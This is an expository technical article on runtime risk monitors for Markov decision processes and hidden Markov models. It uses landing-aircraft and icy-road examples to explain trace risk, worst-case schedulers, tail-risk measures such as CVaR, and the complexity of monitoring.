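# Runtime risk monitoring of Markov decision processes and its use as a safety check on autonomous agents

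## Markov models, partial observation and runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside another system, reads its sensor reports or event logs as they arrive, and estimates whether the system is in danger. Engineers add monitors to aircraft, cars and robots as a second line of protection, because testing before deployment never covers everything that can happen afterwards. Some monitors use a mathematical model of the system, such as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which some events happen by chance and others depend on choices whose probabilities are unknown. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) posed the problem of monitoring such a system through imperfect sensors and introduced it with the example of a landing aircraft.

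Suppose an autonomous plane is descending towards a runway that a maintenance vehicle may be about to cross. The plane's perception module reports the vehicle's position, but some reports are wrong, and errors are more common at a distance. The plane has to decide whether to land or to abort the landing and go around. A single report from far away is weak evidence, so the plane needs to estimate the risk of landing given the whole sequence of reports it has received.

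### States, actions and schedulers

In the toy version of the scene, the plane is in zone D2, D1 or D0, with D0 the closest to the runway, and the vehicle is on the right, in the middle or on the left. Each combination of zone and vehicle position is a *state*, so there are nine states. The dangerous state is the one with the plane in D0 and the vehicle in the middle.

The vehicle's movement depends on whether it perceives that the plane is making progress and whether it has received a command to wait. Each combination of these conditions is an *action*. For every state and available action, the model lists *transition probabilities*, the chances of each possible next state. For example, if the vehicle starts on the right, perceives the plane's progress and has no command to wait, it stays where it is with probability 1/2 and moves to the middle with probability 1/2.

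The perception module has its own small model, which produces an *observation* ("right", "middle" or "left") with probabilities that depend on the true state. Junges and colleagues join the two models into one MDP by pairing their states and multiplying their transition probabilities. The combined MDP consists of a finite set of states, a probability distribution over the starting states, a finite set of actions, the transition probabilities, a finite set of observations, and a function that gives each state a distribution over observations.

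Each run of the system produces a *path*, which is the sequence of true states and actions, and a *trace*, which is the sequence of observations, for instance right, right, middle. The monitor receives only the trace. Many paths can produce the same trace, and one path can produce many traces, because the sensor is noisy.

An engineer can measure sensor noise by showing the module vehicles in known positions and counting the wrong answers, so the model can give it probabilities. Junges and colleagues leave part of the vehicle's behaviour open because precise data on it are lacking. A modeller who wrote down "receives no order to wait, probability 0.05" would be guessing, and every risk figure computed from the model would depend on that guess. The vehicle's behaviour can still include some randomness. In the toy model, the choice of action is open, but its outcome is partly random.

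A *scheduler* is a rule that maps the path so far to a probability distribution over the actions available in the current state. It may always pick the same action in a given state, use the whole history, or choose at random. Once a scheduler is fixed, no choices remain open, so every path has a definite probability.

In older uses of MDPs, the person analysing the model also chooses the actions. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, describe the problem Richard Bellman used to introduce these models in 1957. A machine produces perfect or defective items and sometimes breaks down, and its operator wants the best scheduler for deciding when to inspect it, repair it or wait. In the landing problem, somebody else makes the choices, and the monitor cannot know which scheduler is in force. Junges and colleagues therefore assume the worst one, so the monitor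 reports the highest expected risk that any scheduler could produce, given the trace.

This convention is cautious, and the reported risk may be higher than any that would occur in practice, because the scheduler can use the full history of true states, which could be more than any real driver or ground controller knows. However, the figure is valid without any data on how drivers behave, provided the rest of the model is right.

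This setting is easy to confuse with a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which has the same components. The task in a POMDP is to find a good decision rule for an agent who sees only the observations, while a monitor only has to estimate the danger from observations that have already arrived. Finding a decision rule is very hard in general, and Baier and colleagues list several versions of that problem that are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance.

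### One family of models

Several simpler models are special cases of the MDP, and most earlier work on monitoring used one of them.

An MDP in which every state has exactly one available action is a *Markov chain*. Its next state depends only on the current one and on chance. If an observer sees the chain's observations but not its states, the model is a *hidden Markov model* (HMM). *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) gives a small example, a three-state HMM for commands sent to a Mars rover, in which the log records only events. The system enters one of these states from its predecessor with probability 0.93. In that state, the logged event is a command success with probability 0.97 and a command failure with probability 0.03.

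Removing chance instead of choice gives a *Kripke structure*, the purely nondeterministic model, in which every action leads to one definite next state. The model has no probabilities, so given a trace, each state is either possible or impossible.

| Model | Chance | Open choice | What a monitor can know after a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke structure | no | yes | a set of possible states |
| Hidden Markov model | yes | no | one probability distribution over states |
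| MDP with observations | yes | yes | a set of probability distributions, since each scheduler yields its own |

### Belief and Bayes' rule

A *belief* is a probability distribution over the states the system may now be in. Bayes' rule updates the belief after a new observation. It multiplies each state's probability before the observation by the probability that this state would have produced the observation, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the new probabilities add up to one.

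The airport example gives a small case. Fix the action at every step to the one described above (progress perceived, no order to wait), which makes the model an HMM. The vehicle starts on the right with the plane in D2. After one step the plane is in D1, and the vehicle is on the right or in the middle with probability 1/2 each. Now the perception module reports "middle". It would do so with probability 1/3 if the vehicle were still on the right and with probability 3/4 if it were in the middle. The arithmetic is:

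- right: 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6
- middle: 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8
- sum: 13/24

Dividing each product by the sum gives a belief of 4/13 (about 0.31) for the right and 9/13 (about 0.69) for the middle. The report has shifted the estimate considerably towards the middle, but there is still a nearly one in three chance that the module is wrong.

The next report is "left". Repeating the calculation gives a probability of about 0.999 that the vehicle has reached the left side and the plane is in D0, and about 0.0001 for the feared state. Junges and colleagues also run the same three reports through the model with its probabilities removed, which is a Kripke structure. Four states remain possible, with the vehicle in the middle or on the left and the plane in D1 or D0, and the feared state is among them. A monitor built on the Kripke structure would therefore have to warn against a landing that looks almost certainly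 clear.

The HMM does better here, but only because the action was fixed in advance. If the vehicle had been ordered to wait, the belief would be computed from the wrong transition probabilities. The MDP keeps the sensor's probabilities but does not fix the action, so the monitor has to track many beliefs at once.

### What a monitor returns

Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, in *On Probabilistic Monitorability*, describe monitors as observing a finite trace of events without intervening. In the classical theory, a monitor checks the trace against a stated property. It accepts if the events so far guarantee the property and rejects if they rule it out, and both verdicts are final. Otherwise it returns a third verdict, called "unknown" or "inconclusive".

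Runtime monitors often return inconclusive verdicts. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee (2019), in *Predictive Runtime Verification of Stochastic Systems*, gives the example of the property "eventually an error occurs". After two steps without an error, the verdict is "unknown" because an error may still occur. No finite trace can show whether a system satisfies the property that it always eventually answers a request. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, complains that a traditional monitor may return "inconclusive" forever when checking liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens.

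Assuming that a system is random does not let a monitor cover more properties if the monitor has no model of the system. Aceto and colleagues defined probabilistic versions of what it means for a monitor to be correct, and proved that they are equivalent to the classical ones. The proof uses the fact that a correct monitor must work for every Markov chain. If a monitor gives the wrong verdict on one trace, some chain generates that trace with probability one, and the monitor is always wrong on that chain. Aceto and colleagues conclude that a monitor can cover more properties only with additional resources, such as random choices of its own or information about the system.

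A risk monitor uses a model of the system to assess a trace, returning a number after each new observation. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as a function from traces to values between 0 and 1 that estimate the probability of a safety violation within a set number of steps. If the value exceeds a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and a plane, for example, might then abort its landing. Junges and colleagues allow any non-negative number, so the risk can also be an expected quantity, such as the expected time until the system reaches some condition.

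The numbers attached to the individual states have to come from somewhere, and a common source is *model checking*: computing from a model whether, or with what probability, a stated property holds. The basic calculation for an MDP finds the highest probability, over all schedulers, of ever reaching a set of target states, such as crashes. Write x(s) for this probability when the system starts in state s. It is 1 if s is itself a target and 0 if no target is reachable from s. For every other state,

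x(s) = max over actions a of the sum, over next states t, of P(s, a, t) · x(t),

where P(s, a, t) is the probability of moving from s to t under action a. In words, take the most dangerous available action and average the danger of the states to which it may lead. Standard methods such as linear programming solve these equations for all states together. The calculation takes the current state as known, though, and for the monitor it is not known.

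### Before 2021

The earliest work was on hidden Markov models (HMMs). In 2005, Zhang, Hermanns and Jansen's *Logic and Model Checking for Hidden Markov Models* extended an existing probabilistic logic to express properties of HMMs, so that they could be model checked. In 2008, Prasad Sistla and Abhigna Srinivas studied how to monitor running systems. Aceto and colleagues describe two of their methods. The first uses counters and can reach a desired accuracy, but it requires knowledge of the HMM. The second uses random choices and does not require that knowledge. It rejects with probability one every run that violates the property, and its stronger form also accepts with positive probability every run that satisfies the property.

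Their properties concerned the observations a system emits. Wilcox (2010), in *Runtime Verification for Stochastic Systems*, wanted to monitor requirements about the hidden states, because no car has a reliable sensor for everything that can wear out. The monitor pairs each physical state with a record of whether the safety requirement still holds, and keeps a probability distribution over the pairs. At each step, it computes the probability that the system has met the requirement so far. Wilcox tested it on a model of an actuator in a lane-keeping system. Wilcox and Williams (2010), in *Runtime Verification of Stochastic, Faulty Systems*, presented the approach as lifelong verification for machines that degrade with age.

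Stoller and colleagues estimated hidden states for a different reason. Monitoring slows a program down, so some monitors skip events, which leaves gaps in the trace. Their method uses an HMM to estimate what happened in the gaps and computes the probability that the run satisfied the property. On simulated rover software, it was much more accurate than checking the incomplete trace as though nothing were missing. They also remark that a fairly rough model is good enough for this purpose, but it would be dangerous to assume this when the risk estimate itself comes from the model.

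All of these methods need someone to supply the HMM, either by hand or by training. In 2018, Babaee, Gurfinkel and Fischmeister built the training into their monitoring tool, *Prevent*. It learns an HMM from sample runs, computes in advance the probability that each state leads to a violation within a given number of steps, and stores these probabilities in a table. While the system runs, the monitor works out the single most likely current state and looks up its probability. They tested the tool on a standard problem in distributed computing and on recorded autopilot traces from a six-rotor drone.

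The lookup is fast, but it discards the rest of the belief. In the airport calculation, a monitor of this kind would keep "middle" and drop the 4/13 chance that the vehicle was still on the right. That makes the estimate cautious in this case, but if the less likely state were the dangerous one, the monitor would miss the danger. For this reason, Junges and colleagues object that Prevent does not give a conservative estimate of risk.

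None of these monitors allowed for nondeterministic choices, which have no assigned probabilities. Monitors for Kripke structures did, but they did not model probabilities. The 2021 paper was the first to treat probability, nondeterminism and partial observation together, and it gave two algorithms for computing the risk of a trace. Aceto and colleagues point out that both algorithms need the MDP as input, so neither applies to a system whose inner workings are unknown.

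## From the risk of a state to the risk of an observed trace

Junges and colleagues first give every state a number for how dangerous it is. They then compute the risk of a trace by averaging those numbers over the states the system may be in.

### The state-risk function

The *state-risk function* r assigns each state a non-negative number for how dangerous it is to be in that state. The definition sets no other condition, so whoever builds the monitor decides what the numbers mean.

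The simplest way to define state risk is to assign 1 to the dangerous states and 0 to all others, as van der Maas and Junges (2025) do in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*. In their example, a car can be on a dry road, on an icy patch or off the road, and only the off-road state gets a 1. The risk of a trace is then the probability that the car has already left the road.

An alarm at that point comes late. The monitor can warn earlier if r(s) is the probability that a failure occurs within a fixed number of steps (the *horizon*) from s. Junges and colleagues did this in their experiments. In one, a robot moves around a grid with charging stations, and r is the probability that its battery runs out within the horizon. In another, r is the probability that two robots collide. The second robot has a preferred direction that the monitor cannot observe, so two states that look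 identical to the monitor can have different risks.

The horizon needs to be chosen with some care because r depends on it. Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.01 at every step, whatever its state. Then r is about 0.10 for a horizon of ten steps and 0.63 for a hundred. Without a horizon, r is 1 in every state, and the monitor cannot distinguish good states from bad ones.

If r is an expected cost, it can be the expected time until a vehicle has crossed the runway, since a slow vehicle is in the plane's way for longer. Risk can also be the probability of a failure multiplied by its impact. Skurka and colleagues say that this is the usual meaning of risk, and that their own definition, which is only a probability, extends to it easily.

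In all these cases r depends only on the current state. If the danger also depends on the past, for instance on whether a driver has already received a warning, the modeller has to record that fact in the state.

### Computing r with temporal logic

Nobody can fill in r by hand for a large model, such as the benchmark in the 2021 paper that has 377,101 states. Junges and colleagues instead describe the danger in a formula and use a model checker, Storm, to compute the formula's value in every state. They write the formulas in PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), a language for statements about how likely future events are.

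PRISM, another probabilistic model checker, accepts formulas such as `P<0.1 [ F<=100 num_errors > 5 ]`, where `F<=100` means "at some point within 100 steps". PRISM's *The P operator* explains that such a formula is true or false in each state. This one is true in a state if, starting from there, the probability of having more than five errors within 100 steps is below 0.1.

A state-risk function requires the probability itself, which the model checker returns when the query uses `P=?` instead of `P<0.1`. PRISM's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives `P=? [ F<=T q=1 ]` as the pattern for an event within T time units. In an MDP, the probability depends on future choices, so a cautious modeller takes the maximum over schedulers.

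The earlier equation for x(s), the highest probability of reaching a target, can be adapted to a horizon of H steps by adding a step count. Let x_k(s) be the highest probability of failing within k steps from state s. For k = 0, it is 1 in the failure states and 0 elsewhere. Substituting the values for k − 1 steps into the right-hand side of the equation gives the values for k steps. Repeating this H times gives the risk r(s) = x_H(s). Skurka and colleagues give a three-state example with a horizon of one step. The failure state has risk 1, the initial state has risk 0.3, which is its highest probability of moving to the failure state, and the remaining state has risk 0.

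For expected costs, the formula `R{"time"}=? [ F q=1 ]` returns the expected time until q equals 1. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* explains that this value counts as infinite if the probability of ever reaching the goal is below 1. A vehicle with even a tiny chance of stopping permanently on the runway would therefore have an infinite expected crossing time, but r has to be finite. Adding up the cost over a fixed number of steps avoids the problem.

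### The trace-risk formula

With r in hand, the risk of a trace τ is

R(τ) = sup over schedulers σ of the sum, over paths π as long as τ, of Pr_σ(π | τ) · r(last(π)).

Reading from the right:

- last(π) is the state in which the path π ends, and r(last(π)) is the risk of that state.
- Pr_σ(π | τ) is the probability that the system took the path π, given that the monitor received the trace τ and that the scheduler σ settled the open choices.
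- The sum weights the risk of each final state by the probability of the path that led there, so it is an average.
- "sup" (supremum) is the smallest number that no scheduler's average exceeds. Junges and colleagues prove that some scheduler always reaches it, so it is simply the maximum.

Bayes' rule gives the conditional probability:

Pr_σ(π | τ) = Pr(τ | π) · Pr_σ(π) / Pr_σ(τ).

The first factor, Pr(τ | π), is the probability that the sensors produce this trace along this path, and the scheduler does not affect it. The second, Pr_σ(π), multiplies the transition probabilities along the path by the probabilities with which the scheduler picks its actions. The divisor, Pr_σ(τ), is the total probability of the trace over all paths. If a scheduler makes the trace impossible, the fraction becomes 0/0, which Junges and colleagues set to 0, so such a scheduler cannot raise the maximum.

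The scheduler affects both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, so it can raise the risk of a trace either by steering the system towards danger or by making the harmless explanations of the trace less likely.

The icy-road model of van der Maas and Junges is an HMM, so it needs no scheduler and illustrates the rest of the formula. The car's sensor recognises a dry road but reports "icy" both when the road is icy and when the car is off the road. Three paths are consistent with the trace dry, icy, icy, and their total probability is 11/20. One of them ends on the ice and has probability 9/40, so its conditional probability given the trace is 9/22. The other two end off the road and have a combined conditional probability of 13/22. Since r is 1 off the road and 0 elsewhere, the trace risk is 13/22, or about 0.59. One step earlier, after dry, icy, it was 0.10.

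The monitoring problem is to decide whether R(τ) exceeds a threshold λ. With λ = 0.25, the icy-road monitor raises an alarm after the second "icy" but not after the first. Van der Maas and Junges also allow two thresholds, one for safe traces and a higher one for unsafe traces, and a monitor may classify the traces in between as either safe or unsafe.

Junges and colleagues call the special case λ = 0 the *qualitative* monitoring problem. R(τ) is above 0 exactly when some path that fits the trace ends in a state with positive risk. The path's probability doesn't matter, so the monitor only has to search for one such path. On the icy road, a monitor with λ = 0 would raise an alarm at the first "icy".

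### The average and the maximum

A more cautious monitor could report the highest r among all states that are still possible, however unlikely. For Kripke structures, which have no probabilities, Junges and colleagues prove that this maximum equals the trace risk. In models with probabilities, the two can differ greatly. In the airport calculation with a fixed action, the feared state had a probability of about 0.0001 after the reports "right", "middle", "left". If r is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the average is about 0.0001 and the maximum is 1.

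Checking whether the maximum exceeds λ reduces to the qualitative problem. One sets r to 1 in every state whose risk is above λ and to 0 in every other state, then checks whether the new trace risk is positive. The sizes of the probabilities don't affect the answer. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, consider this kind of worst-case analysis unreasonably pessimistic for most probabilistic systems. Over an unlimited run, it even counts outcomes with probability zero, such as a fair coin never landing heads.

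In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) criticize both extremes, judging risk by the worst case and judging it by the average. An autonomous car that had to rule out every possible crash could never drive, and few passengers would be reassured that a car does not crash on average.

Skurka and colleagues point out that, if the model is right, the average is the estimate with the smallest mean squared error. But squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, and for a safety monitor an underestimate is usually worse.

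How much information the average loses depends on what r measures. If r is a probability of failure, the average is the probability of failure given the trace. The chance of a crash is 1% whether the system has a 1% chance of being in a state where a crash is certain or is known to be in a state where the chance of a crash is 1%. The main difference is that another observation may reveal which state the system is in in the first case, while in the second the state is already known.

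If r is a cost, the loss is more serious. Suppose a scraped wing has a risk of 1 and a destroyed aircraft has a risk of 100. A certain scrape and a 1% chance of destruction both have an expected risk of 1, so a monitor with a threshold of 2 raises no alarm for either. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, criticized "probability times consequence" in general because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent minor loss. In their view, risk is the whole curve showing how likely each level of damage is, and the mean is not enough to describe it. Paté-Cornell (2025) accepts the probability of failure in a given time frame as one definition of risk, and describes risk by the distribution of outcomes when the consequences matter too.

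A monitor that compares risk with a threshold still has to reduce the curve to one number. That number need not be the mean.

### Tail risk

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst cases only. One chooses a fraction α, say 5%, and averages the risk over the worst 5% of the probability. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the maximum. An older measure, *value at risk* (VaR), is the level that the risk exceeds with probability at most α. The scraped wing and the destroyed aircraft come out as follows:

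| Measure | 1% chance of risk 100, otherwise 0 | Certain risk of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| VaR, α = 5% | 0 | 1 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 20 | 1 |
| CVaR, α = 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Maximum | 100 | 1 |

The figure of 20 is the average over the worst 5% of cases, made up of the 1% with risk 100 and another 4% with risk 0. VaR wrongly rates the possible loss of the aircraft as the safer situation, because a 1% event lies beyond its 5% cut-off. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which issues guidelines for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR for assessing market risk. They also propose six conditions that any sensible risk measure for robots should meet. CVaR, the average and the maximum all meet them, so the conditions don't determine which of the three to use.

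A belief over finitely many states calls for some care with the definition. Textbooks often describe CVaR as the average of all cases beyond the VaR, which works for continuous distributions. In the table's first example, that rule would average only the cases above 0 and return 100 at the 5% level. Křetínský and Meggendorfer correct the definition by counting just enough of the cases at the cut-off to make up the chosen fraction. An equivalent formula is

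CVaR_α(X) = the minimum over w of w + E[max(X − w, 0)] / α,

where E stands for the average.

*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) studies the setting closest to a monitor's. Its agents choose actions under partial observation, and it separates uncertainty about how the future will unfold from uncertainty about the system's current state. Earlier work on CVaR in such models dealt with the future. Pariente and Indelman apply CVaR to the current belief, because an average over the belief can mask dangerous states. However, when the planner approximates the belief with a limited number of samples, the bound on the resulting error grows in proportion to 1/α. A monitor that concentrates on the worst 1% would need an accurate estimate of a small part of its belief.

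Replacing the average with CVaR makes a real difference only when r can take values between 0 and 1. If r is always 0 or 1, and the dangerous states have total probability p, the formula gives p/α, capped at 1. Using CVaR with a threshold λ below 1 is then the same as using the average with the lower threshold αλ.

In an MDP, a monitor would take the highest CVaR over the beliefs that the different schedulers produce. *Risk-sensitive Affine Control Synthesis for Stationary LTI Systems* (2024) defines a measure of this form, "worst-case CVaR", as the largest CVaR over the family of probability distributions with a given mean and variance.

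The algorithms would have to change too. For the ordinary trace risk, Junges and colleagues prove that schedulers that never choose at random are enough to reach the maximum. This fails for CVaR, which, as Křetínský and Meggendorfer observe, is not linear when strategies are mixed. For example, at α = 50%, a certain risk of 1 and a one-in-four chance of risk 2 both have a CVaR of 1, but a fair coin toss between them has a CVaR of 1.25, which is worse than either alternative. Křetínský and Meggendorfer give a polynomial-time method for optimising CVaR in MDPs with a single payoff, but it is meant for designing a good strategy and does not condition on an observed trace.

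Robotics already has runtime monitors based on tail risk. *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) describes one for a robot navigating among moving obstacles. For each obstacle and each future step of the robot's current plan, the monitor predicts how far the robot might fall short of its safety margin and takes the CVaR of that shortfall. It then scales these values and adds them up. If the total exceeds a budget, the robot changes its plan, for instance by slowing down or taking another corridor.

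In 100 simulated runs with 30 obstacles, the robot collided in 3% of runs with the monitor and in 4% with only a filter that corrects the next movement, a very small difference. In a harder setting, where the prediction errors changed during the run, the full system had 83.3% fewer collisions than the filter alone. Suganda and Hu's filter also uses CVaR, so these results are better evidence about the benefit of looking several steps ahead than about the benefit of using tail risk instead of an average.

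### A two-state example

The trace risk already assumes worst-case choices in the MDP, and CVaR also gives more weight to bad random outcomes. The following small example, derived from the definition with invented numbers, shows how strongly the assumption of worst-case choices can affect the risk.

A system is in a safe state A with probability 0.99 and in a dangerous state B with probability 0.01, and r is 0 in A and 1 in B. A has two possible actions, one that makes the sensor show x and one that makes it show y. B has only one action, which always makes the sensor show x. The monitor receives x.

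Let q be the probability that the scheduler picks the x-action in A. The total probability of seeing x is then 0.01 + 0.99q, and the risk is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99q).

| Probability q of showing x in A | Risk after x |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 (a fair coin) | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.092 |
| 0 | 1 |

With a fair coin, the observation x barely changes the estimate. The worst scheduler always picks y in A, so x can only have come from B. The trace risk is therefore 1, and the monitor raises an alarm at any threshold below 1. This holds for any positive starting probability of B, even one in a million.

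The observation x has probability 0.01 under this worst scheduler and 0.505 under the fair coin. A statistician would treat x as evidence against the worst scheduler, but the trace-risk formula cannot reflect this because it assigns no probabilities to schedulers. It covers every scheduler that makes the trace possible.

Some knowledge about the choice can greatly lower the maximum risk. If A must show x at least 10% of the time, the risk is at most about 0.092. At a threshold of 0.05, raising that minimum to about 19% would be enough to prevent the alarm.

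Such a limit constrains the risk less on longer traces. Suppose the system stays in its state, makes a new choice at every step, and shows x three times in a row. The fair coin gives a risk of about 0.07, but the 10% limit now allows a risk of 0.91 because the scheduler can use the lowest permitted probability at every step.

### What the scheduler knows

In the example, the worst scheduler does not need access to the hidden states, because it always picks y in A and has no choice in B. That access is a separate source of pessimism.

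Suppose instead that both actions are available in both states. A decision-maker who cannot tell A from B has to show x with the same probability in each, so observing x carries no information and the risk stays at 0.01. A scheduler with access to the true state can pick y in A and x in B, and the risk is 1 again.

In *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, Giro and D'Argenio describe the same effect with a guessing game. One man tosses a coin and hides it, and another guesses heads or tails. The guesser should be right half the time, but standard model checking gives a maximum probability of 1 for a correct guess, because it allows an "almighty" scheduler that bases the guess on the hidden coin.

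This is acceptable for a safety monitor because the maximum over all schedulers, ill-informed and well-informed, is never lower than the risk under the real decision-maker. The real decision-maker may also have more information than the monitor. The driver at the airport, for instance, knows exactly where the vehicle is. A monitor that considered only schedulers with no more information than it has could therefore underestimate the risk.

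The needless alarms come from schedulers that use information nobody has. Junges and colleagues also tested an airport model in which the sensor switches randomly between two internal states. The scheduler has access to the full state, including the sensor's, so it can send the vehicle across the runway exactly when the sensor is least reliable, which a driver could do only by luck.

Restricting each decision-maker to what it can know would remove these cases but make the computation much harder. Giro and D'Argenio proved that, under such a restriction, no algorithm can compute or even approximate the maximum probability of reaching a set of states in runs of unlimited length. A monitor's trace is finite, so a program could in principle try all the relevant rules, but their number grows very quickly. Van der Maas and Junges use a related restriction, in which a scheduler must pick the same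 action in all states of the same group. Finding a good scheduler of this kind is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. *Distributed probabilistic input/output automata*, a later work by Giro and D'Argenio, offers a partial remedy with a refinement technique that uses ordinary model checking to tighten the overestimated bounds.

Limiting the choices themselves is easier. The modeller can delete actions that the airport's rules make impossible. *Bounded Fairness for Probabilistic Distributed Algorithms* adapts bounded fairness, which rules out schedulers that neglect one part of a system for too long, to MDPs. Skurka and colleagues use interval HMMs, which put a lower and an upper bound on each probability, much like the 10% limit in the example.

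Every such limit is an assumption about the real system, and a wrong one can make the monitor miss danger. Skurka and colleagues prove that their monitor never reports less risk than the ideal one if the true probabilities lie within the intervals. If A showed x only 5% of the time, the true risk after one x would be about 0.17, nearly twice the 0.092 the monitor would report.

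## How monitoring differs from verification before deployment

Engineers mostly use model checkers before a system goes into service, to find the highest or lowest probability of a property over all schedulers, starting from the initial state. Baier and colleagues give the example of several jobs sharing a few identical processors, and ask for the highest probability that all the jobs finish within 10,000 steps. The answer covers every run that the model allows. The calculation also produces a scheduler that reaches the highest or lowest probability, so an engineer who finds the risk too high can see how it arises.

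A monitor assesses the risk of a single run that is already under way. In the airport example, offline verification gives the highest probability of a collision over all landings, while the monitor estimates the danger of the current landing after the reports "right", "right", "middle". This plane may be in enough danger that it should go around, even if collisions at the airport are extremely rare.

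### Average risk in a Markov chain

In a Markov chain the two answers are closely related. Call the expected state risk at step n, computed before any observation arrives, the *prior risk* at that step. Each trace τ that the monitor could have received by then has a probability Pr(τ) and a risk R(τ), and

sum over traces τ of Pr(τ) · R(τ) = prior risk at step n.

We can derive this by replacing R(τ) with its definition, the sum over paths π of Pr(π | τ) · r(last(π)). Multiplying Pr(π | τ) by Pr(τ) gives the joint probability of the path and the trace. Summing this over all traces leaves Pr(π), so the total is the sum over paths of Pr(π) · r(last(π)), which is the prior risk. This is the law of total expectation applied to what Skurka and colleagues call the ideal monitor for an HMM.

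The two-state example shows that risk can be low on average but high after a particular observation. The system is in the dangerous state B with probability 0.01 and in the safe state A otherwise, and B always shows x. Suppose A shows x with a fixed probability of 0.01 and y otherwise, which makes the model a Markov chain.

| Observation | Probability | Risk given the observation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
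| x | 0.0199 | 0.503 | 0.01 |
| y | 0.9801 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who accepts any risk below 2% would approve this system. But x appears in about one run in fifty, and in those runs the system has about a 50% chance of being in danger.

The identity also limits how often alarms can occur. Since risks are never negative, the share of runs whose risk exceeds λ at a given step is at most the prior risk divided by λ. With a prior risk of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.25, the share is at most 4%. This limit applies to each step separately, so a monitor that checks the risk at a hundred steps may raise at least one alarm in a much larger share of runs.

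### A different worst case for each trace

In an MDP, the identity holds for each scheduler taken separately, but the monitor does not use the same scheduler for every trace. If the choice in A is open again, the prior risk is still 0.01, because the scheduler cannot move the system between A and B, and the trace risk after x is still 1. Under the scheduler that produces this trace risk, x has a probability of only 0.01, so the average trace risk equals the prior risk. But if the real system picks x in A half the time, the monitor reports a risk of 1 in 50.5% of runs, and its reports average 0.505.

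This gets worse if we change the example so that B shows x or y with probability 1/2 each. After x, the worst scheduler is the one that always picks y in A, and after y, it is the one that always picks x. Under that scheduler the observation can only have come from B, so the trace risk is 1 in both cases. No single scheduler could make the risk 1 after both observations, but the formula takes the maximum separately for each trace. The monitor therefore raises an alarm on every run, although the system is in danger in only 1% of runs. Without a sensor, it would have reported 0.01. Statisticians call this effect *dilation*. Whatever the observation is, it widens the range of possible probabilities, here from exactly 0.01 to anything between about 0.005 and 1.

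Half of the identity still holds. Under any scheduler, the monitor's reports average at least the prior risk under that scheduler, so the monitor does not underestimate risk on average. But the limit on the share of alarms no longer holds, so a reassuring offline result does not mean that alarms will be rare. The same applies to the interval HMMs of Skurka and colleagues, because the real system has one set of transition probabilities, while their monitor takes the maximum over all permitted sets separately for each trace.

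### How hard the two problems are

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the worst-case time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

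| Question | Time limit or trace | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Can this trace end in a state with positive risk? | trace given | NL |
| Does the risk of this trace exceed a positive λ? | trace given | P-complete |
| Can the probability of ever reaching a target exceed λ? | none | in P |
| Can the probability of reaching it within H steps exceed λ? | H written in digits | PSPACE-hard |
| Is this the best first action for reaching it within H steps? | H written in digits | EXPTIME-complete |
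| Does an agent that cannot see the states have a plan that succeeds with probability above λ? | none | undecidable |

The qualitative problem in the first row, where λ = 0, is in NL (nondeterministic logarithmic space), the class of problems that a program can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. The algorithm of Junges and colleagues guesses a path one state at a time and stores only the current state, the next state and a counter. In a model with a million states, each state's number takes 20 bits. Real computers cannot guess, but they can solve the problem in polynomial time with an ordinary graph search.

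For positive thresholds, Junges and colleagues prove that the problem is P-complete. They give an algorithm based on model checking that solves it in polynomial time. P-completeness means that the problem is among the hardest in P, and computer scientists generally expect that parallel processors can't speed up such problems by much.

Offline verification is not always harder than monitoring. Linear programming finds the highest probability of *ever* reaching a target in polynomial time. Adding a time limit makes the problem harder because the standard method updates every state's value once per time step. A limit of H = 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write but requires a million rounds of updates, and each further digit multiplies the work by ten. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, studied the same effect for costs, such as whether some travel plan keeps a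 trip under 15 hours with probability above 0.9. The standard method takes time polynomial in the budget, which is exponential in the budget's number of digits. They proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete for MDPs without cycles and EXPTIME-complete in general.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, though nobody has proved it. EXPTIME-complete problems have been proved to have none. In *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved that deciding whether a given first action is optimal when H steps remain is EXPTIME-complete. The complexity of this problem had been open since 1987. One obstacle they describe is that a value may halve at every step, so writing it down exactly can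 take exponentially many bits.

These results concern very large time limits. For a horizon of ten or a few hundred steps, model checkers can compute r in practice by repeating the update that many times.

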